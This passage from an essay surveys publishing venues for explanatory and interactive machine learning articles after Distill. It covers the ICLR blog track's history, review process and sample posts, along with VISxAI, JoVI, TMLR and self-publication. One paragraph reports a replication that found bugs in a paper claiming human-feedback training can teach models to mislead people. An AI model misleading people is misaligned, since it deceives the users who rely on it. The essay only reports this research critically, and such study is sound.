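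Anthropic has more reason to archive the data behind its figures than Distill had. Anyone can regenerate pictures of InceptionV1, but outsiders can't regenerate an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku without its weights. If the data behind those graphs disappeared, readers would have only the papers' simplified drawings and descriptions.

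## The ICLR blog track and other venues since Distill

In July 2021 Distill's editors advised most authors to self-publish. Two months later, five researchers proposed that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, start publishing blog posts. ICLR agreed, and its blog post track has run every year since 2022.

### Why a conference wanted blog posts

In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, the track's founding proposal, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues argued that competition for conference places tempts researchers to oversell their results. They thought blog posts were a good place to discuss a paper's weaknesses, but few researchers had the resources to write them. The well-known blogs belonged mostly to established researchers or to companies that employed designers and writers. If a conference published it, a single good post could count as a publication and find readers, even if its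 author had no blog. Their model was Nicolas Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who wrote textbooks together under one invented name because the existing ones were out of date.

This was close to Distill's original theory that authors needed recognition. Bubeck and colleagues thought Distill had reached only a small part of the field because it had no link to a big conference and because its diagrams intimidated most authors. Distill's editors agreed about the diagrams but no longer believed that a venue made much difference.

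The new track therefore offered recognition for less work than Distill required. Its founders said they wanted to avoid Distill's 100 hours per article, and they accepted only Markdown, a simple text format that allows images, videos and equations. They also said that readers could easily download and archive such posts, which is much harder with an interactive article.

### How the track grew

At first, authors could write only about papers that ICLR had published. The 2024 call for posts extended this to papers from any leading venue, and the 2025 *Call for blog posts* added general concepts, the effects of AI on society, and research ideas that hadn't worked.

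| Year | Submissions | Accepted posts | What authors could write about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 60 | 20 | ICLR papers |
| 2023 | No figure | 11 | Recent ICLR papers |
| 2024 | No figure | 22 | Recent papers from any leading venue |
| 2025 | 96 | 48 | Almost any research topic |
| 2026 | No figure | 56 | The same |

The figures for 2022 and 2024 come from ICLR (2024), and those for 2025 from ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. The others are counts of posts listed by ICLR (2023) and ICLR (2026). The track accepted at most a third of submissions in 2022 and half in 2025. It is still tiny compared with the main conference, which had 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 (ICLR, 2026), about 350 for every blog post that appeared.

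The track has also survived a change of leadership, which Distill's editors chose not to attempt. Only one of the five founding chairs, David Dobre, was among the six chairs ICLR listed for 2026. Fabian Pedregosa wrote a 2023 post for the track on momentum, the subject of Goh's article, and was a chair in 2024.

### One post, from submission to page

Zhun Sun's "The Layered Ontology of Models", an essay on meaning and truth in large models, appeared in 2026. ICLR's *A more open process* sets out the route for such a post, and ICLR's *2026* call gives the dates:

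1. The author copies the track's GitHub repository and writes the post as a text file, with "Anonymous" in place of a name.
2. The author asks to add the file to the track's repository. One program checks that the submission changes no other files, and another builds the page at a public web address.
3. By 7 December 2025, the author enters that address on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review.
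4. Reviewers read the live page and post their reviews on OpenReview.
5. ICLR announces its decisions on 21 February 2026. A research group at Tohoku University posted Sun's acceptance as a news item on 7 March (Tohoku University's *Acceptance to ICLR 2026 Blog Track* (2026)).
6. The author restores the name, and by 15 March the organisers add the post to the official site. Sun's page carries the date 27 April, like every other post that year, and an estimated reading time of 31 minutes.

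Decisions came 11 weeks after the deadline. Unlike Madsen at Distill, an ICLR author knows the decision date in advance, but anyone who misses the deadline has to wait a year.

The organisers build the pages before review because many of the 2022 posts needed reworking once they were online. Building them first makes the review less anonymous, since a post's file history on GitHub may reveal who wrote it. ICLR asks reviewers not to look, and compares the situation to reviewing a paper already posted as a preprint.

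Each post's file begins with an instruction to use a page layout called "distill". Authors get that layout, a sample post and the automatic checks, but no editor redesigns their diagrams. The guide provides a folder for interactive figures. Authors can also write the whole post in HTML, the language of web pages, but the organisers don't officially support this.

### Reviewers and conflicts of interest

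According to ICLR's *Reviewing Process*, reviewers mainly judge whether a post adds significant value to the papers it cites and backs this up with clear, accurate arguments. If a post isn't about a particular paper, they judge whether it takes a new view of a relevant topic. In the first year, the organisers asked each submission's main contact to join a pool of reserve reviewers (Bubeck and colleagues). This spreads the work more fairly than Distill did.

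The founders had barred authors from writing about their own or their institution's work. Since 2023, authors have only had to declare this conflict of interest, and reviewers judge whether the post is too kind or too harsh. Authors still must not use a post to advertise their past papers.

One post from 2026 shows both the benefit and the risk of the looser rule. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, who helped invent score-based models, co-wrote "Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models", which explains how those models relate to other ways of generating images from noise. Few people could explain the subject better, but Song and Ermon also have a large stake in how others see it. Distill would have appointed an independent acting editor for an article by one of its editors. ICLR relies on reviewers to notice bias in the text without knowing who wrote it.

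### What the posts contain

Some of the best posts do what Distill wanted its commentaries to do. Andy Arditi's 2026 post, for example, re-examines a result from Park and colleagues (2025) about how language models represent a graph (a set of points joined by lines). Park and colleagues gave a model long sequences in which each item was a neighbour of the previous one in the graph. As the model processed a sequence, its internal representations of the items came to form the shape of the graph. This suggests that the model builds a map and uses it to choose a valid next step.

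Arditi proposed that induction heads are enough, since they repeat whatever followed an item last time. Consecutive items are always neighbours, so this prediction is always valid and the model doesn't need a map. Disabling the heads in these circuits hurt the model's performance much more than disabling random heads.

The map-like picture also has a simpler explanation. The earlier head in an induction circuit passes information one position along, which mixes each item's representation with a neighbour's and makes neighbouring items resemble each other. When Arditi did one round of such mixing on random vectors, the graph appeared again, so the picture is poor evidence that the model uses a map. One of the runners-up for best post in 2025 similarly argued that some of the neat geometry researchers had found in language models arises trivially in spaces with many dimensions.

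Another 2026 post is closer to the replications in Distill's adversarial examples discussion. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll checked the code of an ICLR 2025 paper that claimed training a model on human feedback can unintentionally teach it to mislead people. They reported major bugs in the training setup. After correcting these for one experiment, they found no evidence for the paper's claims. They didn't redo the other experiments, so their result weakens the paper but doesn't refute it. Distill published critiques together with the original authors' replies, but the blog track's rules don't provide for replies.

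Many of the other posts are tutorials or surveys, and some present new methods, which the founders had not asked for. The site's estimated reading times run from 12 to 84 minutes, with a median of 30. Thirteen of the 56 posts list only one author, so one person can produce a post alone. In 2023, three of the 11 posts had the same last two authors, Thomas Goerttler and Klaus Obermayer, each time with a different first author. They may have been using the track to train students.

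Very few posts seem to resemble Distill's articles in form. Of the 56 abstracts for 2026, only one describes its post as interactive, a survey of AI agents that operate computers, and one other mentions animations. The real number is probably higher, since abstracts don't have to mention a post's diagrams.

### Venues from visualization research

The Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability (VISxAI), which Distill's editors recommended to authors in 2021, is much closer to Distill in form. It began in 2018 at IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, and Hohman, who led the review of interactive articles, helped organise it. Authors submit "explainables", which must be visual and interactive and can be Distill-style articles, Idyll pages or code notebooks.

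A committee reviews the workshop's submissions, and authors build and host their own pages. This gives people a deadline and an audience without burdening the organizers with the production work that exhausted Distill's editors. Jochen Görtler, Rebecca Kehlbeck and Oliver Deussen presented "A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes" at the first workshop and published it in Distill the next year.

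The *Journal of Visualization and Interaction* (JoVI) kept more of Distill's structure. It publishes research on visualization and on how people use computers, is free for authors and readers, reviews papers openly and gives its articles DOIs. An experimental track invites papers with new forms of interactivity or review. JoVI is still small, and its subject is visualization, so VISxAI would probably be a better fit for an interactive explanation of a training algorithm.

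### Web articles at TMLR and on arXiv

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a general machine learning journal, announced "Beyond PDF" on 25 November 2025 (TMLR). Authors can now submit articles in an HTML-based format with interactive figures and videos (TMLR home page).

TMLR had not updated its other instructions to cover web articles. In February 2026 its author guidelines still stated that submissions "must be PDF files" (TMLR). In August its general submission page still required the usual LaTeX template, which produces a PDF, and did not mention the new format (TMLR). As of July, its news page had no further updates on Beyond PDF, so there is little evidence yet of how many authors have used it.

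TMLR has the staff to review interactive articles if authors submit them. In 2024 it published more than 908 papers with about 2,000 reviewers and 418 action editors, who manage the reviews (Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), *2024 TMLR Annual Report*). But TMLR judges papers more on correctness than on significance, so it could publish an interactive article that is correct but hard to follow. Distill also rejected sound articles that didn't communicate outstandingly well.

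Journals had tried interactive figures before. F1000's *Interactivity in scientific figures is a key tool for data exploration* described an experiment with the charting company Plotly, in about 2018, that produced 22 interactive figures in seven articles. Readers could, for example, move a slider to redraw the confidence intervals on several graphs at once.

Distill's editors had also imagined a "Distill Arxiv", a preprint server for interactive articles. arXiv now offers HTML versions of many papers beside the PDFs, but its aim is to make papers accessible to more people. It is gradually converting its collection of over two million papers, though a small percentage can't be converted (*HTML as an accessible format for papers*). The HTML is converted from the author's submission, so it normally contains the same fixed figures. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) suggested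 building on these versions by having authors embed ready-made interactive diagrams, but acknowledged that somebody would first have to make the diagrams.

### Self-publication and "World Models"

Distill's editors held up David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's "World Models" (2018) as an example to follow. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program to play simple video games with the help of its own learned simulation of each game. For one game, the program practised entirely inside the simulation. Their website, built with Distill's template and hosted for free on GitHub, let readers play inside the simulation, which conveys what the program had learned better than a screenshot does.

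Ha and Schmidhuber also put a PDF on arXiv and published a conventional paper, "Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution", at NeurIPS the same year. Even the best-known self-published article therefore came with the kind of proxy paper that Distill had wanted to make unnecessary. Many people read the work in its web form, but its formal recognition came through the conference.

Hugging Face has since released a newer template, *Bringing paper to life*, which handles equations, citations and interactive figures. Its sample licence notice closely follows the one at the foot of Distill's articles. It also has a space for a DOI, but the author has to get one. Oderinwale points out that registering DOIs requires fees, stable hosting and somebody to keep the records up to date, which is a lot to ask of an individual, and proposes a shared publisher that would register DOIs for many small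 projects.

| Venue | Who reviews | Interactive web pages | DOI | Who does the production work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR blog track | Anonymous reviewers | Allowed, but the organisers discourage elaborate ones | Not mentioned in the submission guide | Authors, with a template and automatic checks |
| VISxAI | Workshop committee | Expected | Not from the workshop | Authors |
| JoVI | Volunteer reviewers, in the open | Yes | Yes | Authors, with a template |
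| TMLR's Beyond PDF | Anonymous reviewers | Yes, since November 2025 | Not mentioned in the announcement | Authors, in the journal's format |
| HTML papers on arXiv | Nobody; moderators only screen papers | No, because the site converts the author's paper | Yes | Automatic conversion |
| Self-publication | Whoever the authors ask | Yes | Only if the authors arrange it | Authors or their employer |

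None of these venues gives authors the kind of expert help with a draft that Goh got from Distill's editors. The closest substitute is an employer with its own designers and engineers, like Anthropic.

### Did the editors' prediction come true?

Distill's editors predicted that self-publication would prevail and that the main obstacle to interactive publishing was effort rather than the lack of a venue. The evidence mostly supports the second claim. VISxAI, JoVI and TMLR accept interactive work and ICLR tolerates it, but not many articles like Goh's have appeared. Oderinwale wrote in 2025 that Distill had no successor because every piece needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist.

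Authors do add visual devices to ordinary papers when doing so takes little effort. An author can add an icon in minutes, for example. *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,470 visualization papers from 2019 to 2024 and found small additions such as icons, coloured labels and word-sized charts in 374 of them, about a quarter.

But the ICLR track is a poor test of whether effort alone deters authors from writing interactive articles, because its organisers ask them not to make elaborate diagrams. TMLR's new format would be a better test because it has no such rule and belongs to a journal that many researchers already use. If few interactive articles appear there even after TMLR updates its instructions, the most likely reason will be the effort of making the diagrams, unless language models have made them easy to produce by then.

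Self-publication became the main route for the most ambitious interactive articles, judging by the Transformer Circuits Thread, though its authors have a company to pay for their time. Nobody has counted the interactive articles that individuals publish on their own sites, and people remember famous examples like "World Models", so unknown authors may produce a larger share of this work than it seems.

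The prediction was least accurate for explanations and criticism without elaborate diagrams. Distill's founders had hoped to encourage those as well. Writers could have put all 157 posts that ICLR accepted from 2022 to 2026 on a free website, but they chose to meet a deadline and face reviewers, who rejected half of the submissions in 2025. Some probably wanted feedback or a poster session, and others a line on their CV. The notice from Tohoku suggests that at least one research group treats an accepted post as an achievement worth announcing. ICLR has not reported whether employers count the posts as publications.
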